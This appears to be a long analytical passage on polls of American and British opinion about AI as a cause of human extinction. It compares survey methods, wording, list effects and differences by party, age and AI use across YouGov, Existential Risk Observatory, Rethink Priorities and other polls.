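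That left roughly 4,000 written answers to sort. Elsey and Moss drew up 18 categories of threat, plus one for other answers and one for nonsense. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model made by OpenAI, assigned each distinct answer to a category and rated how well it fitted. The researchers then gave the model each answer again with the chosen category and its definition, and had it rate whether the choice was appropriate. A person then reviewed the answers, grouped by category and rating, and confirmed or changed each answer's category. Elsey and Moss thought the model sorted the answers very well, but they kept the human check because they hadn't formally measured its accuracy.

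Climate change came first (58%), followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), and cosmic events such as asteroids and solar flares (25%). AI (9%) was about level with natural disasters (10%). The margin of error on the AI figure would be about 1.5 points for a simple random sample, and somewhat more after weighting.

Climate change ranked first because of how the answers were sorted. Elsey and Moss put answers that said "war" without mentioning nuclear weapons in a separate category. When they combined war with weapons of mass destruction, 75% of people had named at least one of them, compared with 65% who had named climate change or another environmental problem. A similar regrouping would not move AI far up the ranking. Even if AI were combined with natural disasters, and no one had named both, the new category would still rank below cosmic events.

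### Why AI does better on a list

In 2023, 17% of Britons polled by YouGov picked AI from a list. Elsey and Moss report that AI ranked fifth, tied with the bees dying out and 3 points behind asteroids.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Elsey and Moss asked for three causes and YouGov asked for up to three. About 90% of Elsey and Moss's respondents gave exactly three, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average. Giving more answers should have raised AI's percentage in Elsey and Moss's open question, yet it was lower than in YouGov's poll.

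The open question produced about 1.45 times as many answers per person as YouGov's, so the last column of the table multiplies YouGov's figures by 1.45. This rough correction shows how unusual AI is. The first row uses the combined figure for war because someone worried about any kind of war would naturally have chosen nuclear war from YouGov's list.

| Threat | Named without a list, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 | List figure × 1.45 |
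|---|---|---|---|
| War or weapons of mass destruction | 75% | 55% | 80% |
| Climate change | 58% | 38% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% | 42% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| AI | 9% | 17% | 25% |

The corrected list figure is within 5 points of the open one for the first four threats, but 16 points higher for AI. If anything, the correction probably understates this gap. People can't choose the same threat twice, so extra choices would go disproportionately to threats that fewer people had already picked, such as AI.

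The surveys also drew on different panels, and only the open question set a limit of 100 years. The Center for AI Safety's statement, published just before YouGov's interviews, may have raised the 17%. But these differences would have to affect answers about AI far more than answers about the other threats to produce a gap of this size.

Elsey and Moss offer two explanations, which they call speculative. People may not think of extinction from AI on their own, but find it plausible when they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. A list would remove that fear by showing that AI is an acceptable answer.

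The responses about bees suggest that a reminder can be enough to make people choose a threat. On YouGov's list, 17% chose bees, but Elsey and Moss's categories, which they based partly on the answers themselves, don't include bees, so presumably few people wrote that answer. They probably just didn't think of bees, since it's hard to see why anyone would be embarrassed to mention them. The same could be true of AI, though people might also hesitate to write down a threat familiar from science fiction.

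The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes its first study, of 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. Participants named three possible causes of human extinction, read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI, and then answered again. On average, 40% of them added AI to their answers or moved it higher, and the share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video.

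Many people will therefore name AI after a few minutes' exposure to the idea. This fits both explanations, because a news report makes AI a more familiar answer and a more respectable one. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, and the study had no comparison group that read about something else. A better test would be to tell half the respondents that odd answers are welcome, without mentioning AI. If more of them named AI than in the other half, embarrassment would be part of the reason people leave it out.

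### The American series

The Existential Risk Observatory has put its open question to adults in the United States five times. Participants list three events, in order of probability, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Anyone who names AI, robots or computers anywhere on their list counts as aware of the risk, but an answer of "technology" doesn't count. Each survey recruited about 300 fluent English speakers through Prolific.

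| Date | Named AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 2.9 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | 3.4 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | 4.0 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | 4.8 points |
| Summer or autumn 2026 | 34% | 5.4 points |

The margins of error are calculated as if each group were a simple random sample of 300 people, or 350 in April 2023. For the 24% result, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 300) = 4.8 points. The dates of the last two surveys come from the Existential Risk Observatory's latest update, which dates the 24% result to December 2025 and refers to the events of the following summer.

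The margin of error for a change between two surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. That margin is 6.3 points for the rise from 15% to 24% and 7.2 points for the rise from 24% to 34%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either. The 3-point rise between April 2023 and April 2024 has a margin of 5.3 points, so it could easily be chance.

The first increase, from 7% to 12%, is barely larger than its margin of error. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* gives the exact figures as 6.9% and 12.3%. It reports growth of 178%, but 12.3 is 1.78 times 6.9, so the growth was 78%. The Observatory suggests that news coverage of ChatGPT may have caused the increase. By April 2023, at least 80% of participants in every group had heard of the chatbot.

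The Observatory attributes the latest increase to faster progress in AI and to what it calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, which received a lot of media attention. It also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now growing faster than in the previous two years. The data barely support this, because with a 7-point margin, the true increase since December 2025 could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. That range includes the rise of about 4 points that would have occurred by September 2026 at the average pace of the 20 months before December 2025.

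### How far to trust the American percentages

The Observatory doesn't think the 24% result is "a very meaningful number" by itself, because some participants answer carelessly.

The sample is another reason for doubt. A reader of the Observatory's first study warned that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and educated, with 74% having voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and advised caution with unweighted results. Elsey and Moss present their weighting as an improvement on the Observatory's work.

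It is unclear whether a surplus of liberals would raise or lower the figure for AI. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 14% of Kamala Harris voters and 18% of Trump voters chose AI as a likely cause of extinction. By YouGov's September 2026 poll, however, liberals had become much more worried than conservatives that AI could end humanity. If the Observatory's latest participants were as liberal as that reader described, the jump to 34% may exaggerate the change among Americans as a whole.

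A comparison within Britain suggests that results depend heavily on the sample and on which answers count as AI. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, a page by a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, lists an Observatory figure of 19% for the Netherlands and the UK beside the 15% for the United States. Elsey and Moss found 9% in Britain in 2024 with a very similar question. With about 300 participants, sampling error on the 19% would be around 4 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Weighting may account for part of it. The Observatory also counts "computers" as an AI answer, which doesn't fit Elsey and Moss's definition.

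If Britons' answers can differ that much between two surveys on the same platform, the American 24% could be well above or below the national figure. The trend is more reliable, as in YouGov's British series, because the Observatory has kept the same question and source of participants.

The American results also don't show the gap between open and listed answers seen in Britain. In April 2023, 12% of the Observatory's participants named AI unprompted, while Rethink Priorities found that 4% would choose it from a list as the single most likely cause. That difference is to be expected, because the first group could name three causes and the second only one. In 2025, YouGov let people choose up to three causes from a list, and 16% chose AI in August and 12% in September. Both figures are below the 24% who named it without a list that December.

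Part of the reason is again the number of answers. YouGov's American respondents chose about two causes each, counting those who chose none. If they had chosen three, AI's share would have been around 23% in August, almost the same as the Observatory's 24%, and around 18% in September, not far below it. So a list no longer seems to give AI much of an advantage, unlike in Britain in 2024. Perhaps AI now comes to mind easily enough that Americans don't need reminding. But the Observatory's participants may think about AI more than other Americans do, and only a survey that randomly gave half its respondents a list could show which explanation is right.

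### What naming AI shows

Readers of the Observatory's post on the 24% objected that its question doesn't measure how likely people think AI is to cause extinction. The Observatory counts someone as unaware if they know the arguments about AI but consider three other threats more likely. Two people who both name AI could also give very different probabilities that it will cause extinction.

The Observatory accepted both points but doubted that either made much difference. It replied that people see human extinction as "extremely unlikely, almost absurd", so very few have three other serious extinction worries that could keep them from naming AI.

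In YouGov's April 2023 ratings, 44% of Americans called AI at least a somewhat likely cause of extinction, and at least as many said the same of each of six other threats. In the same month, only 12% of the Observatory's participants named AI. The samples differed, but many people evidently consider AI a likely cause without putting it in their top three. If the Observatory's question is meant to measure awareness, it probably misses many people who are aware.

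The reply also does little to answer the second objection. If people regard extinction as almost absurd, those who write down AI may too. They were asked for three causes and had to put something. One reader concluded that if a quarter of the public put AI in their top three, a campaign to raise awareness had nearly achieved its goal. That may be fair about awareness, but it doesn't follow that a quarter of the public is worried.

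The Observatory still prefers its question to asking for a probability. When it asked for probabilities, it found that many participants "would just give a number (sometimes high)" even if they didn't see AI as an extinction risk at all. In its first study, participants put the chance of extinction from AI within a century at 13.5% on average before seeing any article or video, although only about one in ten had named AI as a possible cause.

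## Why does AI land in the middle, and who ranks it higher?

AI lands in the middle partly because pollsters list so many remote threats, which can raise its rank without anyone changing their mind. It came fifth of the eleven threats that YouGov (2025) listed that August, ahead of six that included solar flares, zombies and aliens. Without those six, AI would have come last of five, as it did in the single-choice poll of April 2023, which offered neither zombies nor aliens. It came fifth of nine in that month's concern ratings, ahead of an act of God, asteroids, infertility and aliens.

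A fairer comparison includes only the five threats that all these lists share: nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroids and AI. AI ranked last of the five in both 2025 American polls and in the 2023 British poll. It also ranked last in the April 2023 American polls on every measure except concern.

Pollsters can also lower AI's rank by splitting a leading threat into two entries. If the April 2023 concern ratings had listed war once instead of twice, AI would have ranked fourth of eight.

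A longer list can also lower AI's percentage when people have a limited number of choices. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, the six threats ranked below AI received about a quarter of all choices. If YouGov had left them out, some of those choices would probably have gone to AI. Rating questions largely avoid this problem because people can call as many threats likely as they want.

Another American poll put AI near the bottom of a shorter list. In March 2023 the research company Public First surveyed 2,052 adults and included questions about seven dangers that might arise over the next 50 years. According to AI Impacts, 56% were worried about AI, which placed it sixth. 28% saw a real risk that AI could lead to a breakdown in human civilisation, the lowest share for any of the seven dangers.

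The main puzzle is why people rank AI below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and usually below asteroids too.

### Vividness and dread

People may find it harder to picture AI killing everyone than nuclear war doing so. In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common or likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, participants heard a list of 39 names, with either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or the reverse. Of the 99 people who compared the numbers of men and women, 80 wrongly thought there were more of the sex with the famous names.

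Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found something similar when they asked people how many Americans died of various causes (*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, 1978). People tended to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and murder, and underestimate deaths from less dramatic ones, such as diabetes and stomach cancer.

This explanation fits well with the 18-point jump for nuclear war that YouGov found in Britain after Russia invaded Ukraine. It doesn't fit the figure for pandemics, which was only 3 points higher after two years of COVID-19 than in 2016. Perhaps COVID-19 gave people a vivid example of a pandemic but not of extinction, because nearly everyone survived it.

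Asteroids also don't fit the explanation neatly. Nobody alive has lived through a catastrophic impact, while millions of people use AI every day. But most people know what happened to the dinosaurs, and they can picture an impact without any technical knowledge. To picture AI killing everyone, they have to imagine several more steps, including how a computer program would gain the means to do it.

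In a 2024 British survey by Elsey and Moss, people who named nuclear weapons were also more likely to name a cosmic event, such as an asteroid strike. Elsey and Moss suggest that these people may be more attuned to tangible, dramatic ways for humanity to end, but call the idea highly speculative.

Vividness is too flexible an explanation to accept on this evidence. It can mean recent experience when explaining why nuclear war rises in the polls, and ease of imagination when explaining why asteroids rank above AI, so it could fit almost any ranking. A pollster could test it by asking people how easily they can imagine each threat killing everyone, then checking whether those answers predict which threats they choose.

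Research on dread leads to a different prediction. In *Perception of Risk*, Slovic (1987) described studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new or controllable they were. Two groups of qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, explained much of the variation. Hazards high in dread seem uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic. Unfamiliar ones seem new, hard to observe and poorly understood, and their harm may be delayed. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

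Extinction from AI would presumably score high on both. That could help explain why AI ranked higher by concern than by likelihood in April 2023, and why so many Britons who didn't choose it as a likely cause of extinction still wanted a contingency plan for it. But dread should push AI up the rankings, so it can't explain why AI comes below asteroids. And people who never use AI worry about it least, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if unfamiliarity itself were frightening.

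### Doubts about AI

The most direct evidence of why people discount AI as an extinction threat comes from Americans who rejected the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a first survey, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* put the statement to a new sample, asked people to explain their answers, and sorted the reasons given by the 31% who disagreed. Each person could give several reasons.

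| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

These percentages describe only about 330 people, so the margin of error on the 36% is around 5 points even for a random sample.

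The wording of the statement probably raised that figure. It compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to that comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities points out that such people might still support action on AI. But people also often brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Several said it would harm or kill us long before AI could.

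People who thought AI was not yet a threat often judged it by the technology they knew. One complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't take dictation reliably. Another had written a paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity and noted that, 39 years later, everyone was still here. Rethink Priorities was struck that many people seemed to conclude directly from AI's present limits that nobody needed to worry about it now. They may have assumed there would be time to respond later, but few said so.

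Public First's respondents also judged AI by comparison. Among those who put the risk of extinction from AI in the next hundred years below 1%, the most common reason, given by 53%, was that other things, such as climate change or nuclear war, were more likely to destroy civilisation. That is a good reason to rank AI below nuclear war, but a weak one for putting the risk below 1%. Someone could think nuclear war twice as likely as AI to end humanity and still put the risk from AI at 10%.

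Outright rejection of the danger can't explain most of AI's low ranking. Of the 31% who disagreed with the statement, 23.4% said AI would not cause extinction, or about 7% of the whole sample. Most Americans agreed with the statement, yet only 16% chose AI in August 2025. Many people must accept that AI could cause extinction but think other threats are more likely to.

Doubts about AI's abilities may make extinction from AI seem remote. Progress in AI should have weakened these doubts, but YouGov (2026) found little sign of this in a poll of 1,099 American citizens between 31 March and 2 April. In that poll, 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so, down from 63% in April 2023. The fall may not be real, because more people were unsure in 2026 and the earlier poll included non-citizens, but belief in AI's potential clearly did not surge.

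People also didn't expect AI to improve much. In the same poll, 26% thought AI was better than professionals at scientific research, and 39% thought it was worse. Looking ten years ahead, 28% thought it would be better and 33% thought it would be worse. For running a business, 12% thought AI was already better and 14% thought it would be in ten years. The share concerned about AI ending the human race was 45%, compared with 46% three years earlier. Someone who expects AI to be about as capable in 2036 as in 2026 has little reason to rank it above nuclear war.

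Faith in human control seems to be a less important reason. Few of those who rejected the statement mentioned it, and 80% of those asked in the 2026 poll were concerned that AI would reduce human oversight of decisions.

### One disaster, two labels

AI could cause extinction by starting a nuclear war, or by designing a disease that someone then releases. Respondents who fear these scenarios have to decide whether to count them as AI, nuclear war or a pandemic, and YouGov's question includes no guidance on this.

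Many Americans connect AI with weapons. In a spring 2026 YouGov poll, 72% of respondents were concerned about AI creating harmful weapons, compared with 45% about AI ending the human race. Only 3% trusted military AI systems more than military leaders to make decisions about deadly force.

People also tend to avoid naming the same danger twice. In Elsey and Moss's survey, those who wrote "nuclear war" were less likely to also mention war in general, and those who wrote "climate change" were less likely to add pollution or the environment. Some of this would happen anyway, because each answer leaves less room for others. To allow for that, Elsey and Moss shuffled the answers 1,000 times, keeping each threat's popularity and each person's number of answers the same. Both pairs appeared together less often in the real answers than in the shuffled ones. Someone who imagines AI launching missiles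 might likewise write down only nuclear war. Elsey and Moss didn't highlight any such pattern for AI, but so few people named AI that they could easily have missed one.

AI would rank higher if a small share of the answers for nuclear war were counted as answers for AI. In August 2025, 55% of people chose nuclear war, and AI was 6 points behind asteroids. If one in eight of the people who chose nuclear war had been thinking of a war started by AI, and had not also chosen AI, counting their answers under AI would have moved it into fourth place.

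Still, some polls let people choose more than one threat. In April 2023 respondents could call both nuclear weapons and AI likely causes of extinction, and they still rated AI less likely than any of the other main threats. In August 2025 respondents could choose up to three threats, including both of these, and many chose fewer than three. Overlap should matter most when people can choose only one threat. AI did worst in that format, but so would any threat that people usually rank second or third.

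To measure the effect, a pollster could offer half the sample "artificial intelligence" and the other half "artificial intelligence, including a war or disease it causes". The difference between the two figures would show how much fear of AI is currently recorded under other threats.

### Party and the limit on choices

Republicans choose AI somewhat more often than Democrats do. That doesn't necessarily mean they think it's more dangerous, because far fewer of them use one of their choices on climate change. These are the main results by party from August 2025.

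| Threat | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Climate change | 56% | 33% | 12% |
| A pandemic | 35% | 24% | 19% |
| An asteroid | 19% | 22% | 25% |
| An extreme seismic event | 14% | 15% | 17% |
| AI | 12% | 18% | 18% |
| A religious apocalypse | 5% | 11% | 19% |

AI ranks sixth among Democrats and fifth among Republicans, who place it above climate change. The 6-point gap between the parties has a margin of error of about 7 points after correcting for weighting, because the poll included only 406 Democrats and 286 Republicans. This poll alone therefore doesn't establish a difference. But Republicans were also more likely to choose AI in the single-choice poll of April 2023, by 6% to 3%. Rethink Priorities suggested then that some Republicans who didn't choose climate change chose AI instead.

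For example, suppose two people both put the chance of human extinction at 10% from nuclear war, 5% from a pandemic and 3% from AI, but one puts climate change at 8% and the other at zero. If each chooses the three most likely threats, the first picks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic, while the second picks nuclear war, a pandemic and AI. A poll would count only the second as worried about AI, although both gave it the same chance. The second person would still pick AI after lowering its chance to 1%, despite then being less worried about it than the first.

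This limited-choice effect could explain the whole gap between the parties on AI in August 2025. Democrats made 220 choices per 100 people and Republicans 197, but Republicans chose the less popular threats more often. Without nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, 73 choices remain for Democrats and 111 for Republicans. AI received 16% of the remaining choices in both parties (12 of 73 and 18 of 111).

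The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that free choices caused the gap, since Republicans might really think all the lesser threats more likely. Also, Democrats who named any threat chose about 2.5 on average, so between roughly half and three quarters of them used all three choices. The limit can't have stopped the rest from choosing AI, though it could have affected them indirectly if they felt that two threats were enough.

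British voters show a similar pattern, and the question about contingency plans, which let people choose as many answers as they liked, helps to explain it. These are the January 2022 results by party (YouGov, 2022).

| Threat | Chose it: Conservative | Chose it: Labour | Want a plan: Conservative | Want a plan: Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 30% | 61% | 78% | 92% |
| An asteroid | 30% | 23% | 58% | 61% |
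| AI | 10% | 6% | 39% | 43% |
| A solar flare | 9% | 4% | 41% | 50% |

Conservative voters chose AI, asteroids and solar flares more often than Labour voters did, but were no more likely to support a government plan for any of them. Greater fear of AI among Conservatives would not easily explain why the same pattern appears for asteroids and solar flares. A general dislike of government planning doesn't explain it well either, because the two groups were about equally likely to support a plan for nuclear war (84% and 83%).

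In Britain, though, the number of less popular threats each group chose explains only a small part of the gap. If Labour voters had chosen those threats as often as Conservatives did, AI would have risen from 6% to only about 7%. The remaining 3 points could be due to chance in groups of this size, or Conservatives may have thought AI slightly more likely than the other less popular threats.

In 2024, people who had voted for the right-wing Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI when they weren't given a list of threats. This surprised Elsey and Moss, since Reform's manifesto had not raised concerns about AI. They suspected that Reform voters had more room for AI among their three allowed answers because they rarely named climate change. Most respondents used all three answers, so the limit did affect them. Shawcroft's report that Reform voters put an asteroid strike above climate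 change in January 2025 fits this explanation.

The pattern is similar for ethnicity. Respondents who were neither white nor Asian were less likely than white respondents to name climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and tended to name AI more often.

However, groups that choose climate change less often don't always choose AI more often. In January 2022, 37% of British men chose climate change, compared with 47% of women, but the men seem mostly to have chosen asteroids instead (31% of men and 20% of women). Only a point separated them on AI, which 8% of men and 7% of women chose. American men and women were also within a point of each other on AI in August 2025. In the 2024 British survey, men seemed to name AI a little more often than women, but Elsey and Moss couldn't rule out that there was no difference.

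Elsey and Moss proposed asking people to rate every threat separately. If Reform voters also rated AI as more likely or more worrying than other voters did, the limit on answers couldn't be the whole explanation. American ratings of concern partly test this. In 2023 conservatives were only 3 points more concerned than liberals that AI would end humanity, and by September 2026 they were 17 points less concerned. Neither result suggests that the American right fears AI much more than the left. In Britain, NatCen, a social research organisation, found support for regulating AI equally high among people with left-wing and right-wing views, though people can want regulation for reasons unrelated to extinction.

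A pollster could settle this better by giving half the sample the usual list and the other half the same list without climate change. If Democrats with the shorter list chose AI about as often as Republicans did, the limit on choices would explain the gap. If they still chose it less often, Republicans probably really do tend to rank AI higher.

### Age and use of AI

Younger Americans seem to rank AI higher. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. That gap alone doesn't show a higher ranking, because young people worry more about extinction in general. Before YouGov mentioned any cause, 62% of the younger group and 29% of the older group were concerned about the end of the human race. The gap was about as large for climate change, asteroids and aliens as for AI, but there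 was none for nuclear weapons or world war.

How much people worry in general shouldn't much affect their answers when they can choose only three threats. The age gap still remained in August 2025, when 21% of under-30s and 11% of over-65s chose AI, a 10-point difference with a margin of error of about 8 points. AI ranked third among under-30s, behind nuclear war and climate change and one point ahead of pandemics. It ranked seventh among over-65s, below seismic events and bees.

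The limited-choice effect can't easily explain the age gap. Young people chose climate change far more often than older people did (49% vs. 26%), which left them fewer choices for other threats, but they still chose AI about twice as often. The age gap is therefore much better evidence of a real difference than the party gap.

Older people may doubt AI's abilities more. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found them much more sceptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, and less likely to think it might cause extinction. But the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause in AI research.

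Not all young people are alarmed about AI, either. Among those who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement, 43% of the younger half said other priorities were more important, compared with 28% of the older half. Young people may be more worried about AI and also more likely to think something else is worse.

The age gap may also be recent, or limited to the United States. In Britain in January 2022, 10% of people aged 18 to 24 chose AI, compared with 6% of those aged 25 to 49 and 8% of those 50 and older. Those differences are small enough to be due to chance.

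People who use AI are more worried that it will end humanity than people who don't. In the April 2023 ratings, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about this, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Using a chatbot might make the danger easier to imagine, or people who follow news about AI might be more likely to both try it and read warnings about it.

Age could also explain part of the difference between AI users and non-users. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), as were young and old people, but both users and young people worried more about some other threats. Younger adults also seem more familiar with AI. In August 2025, 34% of under-30s said they understood a great deal about what AI is, compared with 5% of over-65s. Comparing users and non-users of the same age would show whether using AI itself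 makes a difference.

The largest regional gap in August 2025 was between the Northeast, where 25% chose AI, and the West, where 11% did. This 14-point gap is bigger than its margin of error of about 9 points, but with so many groups and threats to compare, a few gaps that size will appear by chance. The much larger AI-only poll of April 2023 found no obvious regional difference.

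## Why do questions about AI alone produce such high figures?

Questions about AI alone produce high figures mainly because people can call AI dangerous without choosing it over other threats. In August 2025, when YouGov let Americans pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 16% chose AI. Ten weeks later, when asked about AI alone, 53% said it was likely to destroy humanity. The results are compatible because someone who thinks AI is likely to end humanity may think the same of nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic.

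Figures from questions about AI alone also varied widely between October 2025 and September 2026, from 27% to 73%, mostly because the pollsters asked about different things.

### Four polls, four questions

The 53% comes from a YouGov (2025) poll for Yahoo. Jain reports the lowest figure, from a survey of registered voters for *The Argument*, an online magazine. In September 2026 Public First polled Americans for the news site Politico. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives most of that poll's results, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds the share who saw little or no risk. The highest figure is from the survey that Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September.

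| Poll | Interviews | People surveyed | Claim about AI | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | "AI will destroy humanity" | Very likely 20%, somewhat likely 34%, not very likely 32%, not likely at all 14% |
| *The Argument* | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity will go extinct because of AI | Likely 27% |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant risk 20%, moderate risk 26%, very small or no risk 22% |
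| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | US adults | Future AI could "potentially threaten human survival" | Very concerned 38%, somewhat concerned 35%, not so concerned 14%, not concerned at all 11% |

The two "likely" answers in the first row add up to 53% before rounding. The claims in quotation marks are the pollsters' own words, and the others are paraphrases from news reports.

### Rating and choosing

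One possible explanation for the gap between 16% and 53% is that AI looks less dangerous next to nuclear war. Two YouGov polls from April 2023 are the best test of this. In the first, 20,810 adults answered a question about AI alone, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that it would end the human race. In the second, 1,000 adult citizens also rated eight other threats, and the figures for AI were 18% and 28%. Total concern was 46% in both polls.

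YouGov designed the second poll partly in response to criticism of the first, and changed several other things. It dropped a question about whether AI would overtake human intelligence. It also moved the question about a pause in AI research, which mentioned "profound risks", to after the one about extinction. And it didn't ask people who had already called extinction from AI impossible how concerned they were.

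So much changed at once that the results could match because separate effects cancelled out. But the other changes should have lowered concern about AI, if they affected it at all. Comparison with other threats could explain the gap only if it cut concern by tens of points and the other changes raised it by about as much. Comparison could still have a small effect, since a sample of 1,000 can't reliably detect a difference of 3 points.

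Making people choose one threat has a much larger effect. In Rethink Priorities' single-choice poll a few days later, only 4% of respondents chose AI. Both polls listed other threats, but only the Rethink Priorities poll limited respondents to one.

A rough calculation shows how much the limit on choices matters. The nine concern percentages from April 2023 add up to 418, so the average respondent was at least somewhat concerned about 4.2 threats. In August 2025, people chose an average of 2.1 causes from YouGov's list. If they had chosen twice as many in the same proportions, AI would have risen from 16% to about 32%.

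That would close more than half the gap with the 43% who told YouGov in June 2025 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The real effect is probably larger, since extra choices would favour threats that rank in the middle, such as AI. But the two lists differed, and people can be concerned about a threat without thinking it one of the most likely causes of extinction.

### What counts as a yes

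The four AI-only polls differ first in how strong a claim they asked about. YouGov asked whether AI "will destroy humanity", which is a prediction. Quinnipiac's claim, that AI could "potentially threaten" human survival, is much easier to accept. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can consistently agree with it, and so can someone who expects a terrible disaster with many survivors.

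Many of Quinnipiac's respondents may not have been thinking of AI acting on its own, either. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Given a list of causes of extinction, some of the 73% would probably choose nuclear war or a pandemic instead of AI.

Public First asked how large the risk was, so the headline figure depends on which answers are counted. Anadolu Agency reports that about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. The exact total is 63%, made up of 26% who called the risk moderate and 37% who rated it higher.

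"Moderate" is as vague as "somewhat likely", and its meaning may depend on the harm. A 5% chance of rain is small, but a person could reasonably call a 5% chance of everyone dying "moderate", or even "significant". Three of the answers in the table count towards the two thirds, including the middle one, which people may choose when they are unsure. YouGov's scale for Yahoo had no middle answer, so a respondent with the same doubts had to choose between "somewhat likely" and "not very likely".

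The Yahoo question also had no "not sure" option, which may have added several points to its 53%. When YouGov asked about concern in March 2025, 15% of people chose "not sure". If the same share of the Yahoo sample had done so, and those people would otherwise have answered like everyone else, the figure would have been about 45%. That is close to the 43% who were concerned in June 2025.

Even after this correction, the Yahoo figure is well above the 27% in *The Argument*'s survey, although both are shares of people who called the outcome likely. The reason is hard to find because Jain's article doesn't quote the question or list the possible answers. Registered voters differ somewhat from adults in general, but hardly enough to halve the figure.

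Part of the difference may come from the phrase "destroy humanity", which people can take less literally than "go extinct". The Yahoo respondents had already answered questions about AI-made content, chatbot addiction, and emotional and romantic relationships with chatbots, so some may have thought of AI ruining human relationships or ways of life. YouGov didn't ask how they understood the phrase.

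The other four predictions in the Yahoo poll give a further reason for caution, because majorities called every one of them likely.

| Prediction | Likely |
|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 63% |
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| AI will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 60% |
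| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

The percentages for the second and third predictions add up to 124, so at least 24% of people must have called both likely, even though the two are hard to reconcile. Some may have been uncertain, since someone who gives each prediction an even chance could call both "somewhat likely" without contradiction. Others may tend to answer "likely" whatever the prediction. Either way, a large part of the 53% probably doesn't reflect a firm expectation that AI will destroy humanity.

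However, people don't agree equally with every alarming statement about AI. In March 2025, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about AI causing the end of the human race and about fifteen other possible effects. Only 37% were concerned about the end of the human race, while at least 64% were very or somewhat concerned about each of the other effects, and 85% about misleading fake video and audio. Respondents evidently found extinction much less worrying or much less believable than the other harms.

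The share of people giving the most emphatic answer varies less between polls than the headline figure. In the Yahoo poll, 20% called the destruction of humanity very likely, and in the Politico poll, 17% chose "almost certain". In the YouGov polls from 2023 to mid-2025 that published the figure, between 14% and 19% were very concerned about AI ending the human race. Most of the variation is in milder answers, such as "somewhat likely" or "moderate". Quinnipiac's 38% "very concerned" is the exception, probably because the claim in its question was so weak.

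This similarity doesn't mean that about a sixth of Americans are convinced AI will end humanity. "Almost certain" is much stronger than "very likely", so far fewer people should choose it. Opinion may have shifted in the eleven months between the two polls, or very worried people may choose the top answer without paying much attention to its exact meaning. Landymore also describes the 17% as almost certain that AI *could* wipe everyone out. If respondents understood the question that way, they may have been sure only that extinction is possible.

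### What "concerned" means

Elsey and Moss pointed out that "concerned" can reflect how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is. A poll might record more concern from someone who thinks extinction is less likely. A person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% might be very concerned, because 1% of eight billion deaths is still 80 million. Another might put the chance at 20% some time in the next few centuries and not be very concerned, because it seems too distant to worry about.

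YouGov's figures on age show that concern about extinction can depend on more than how likely people think it is. In the second April 2023 poll, 30% of adults under 30 thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, from any cause, compared with 13% of those aged 65 or over. The gap in concern about extinction was about twice as wide. YouGov therefore suggests that thinking extinction is more likely or closer is not the only reason younger people are more concerned.

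It's less clear that the ambiguity raises the figures for AI. In that second poll, almost as many people called AI a likely cause of extinction as were concerned about it. Respondents had also rated the likelihood first, so they could express it separately from their concern. If people in the AI-only poll had been using "concerned" mainly to say how bad extinction would be, concern should probably have been higher in that poll than in the second, but it was 46% in both.

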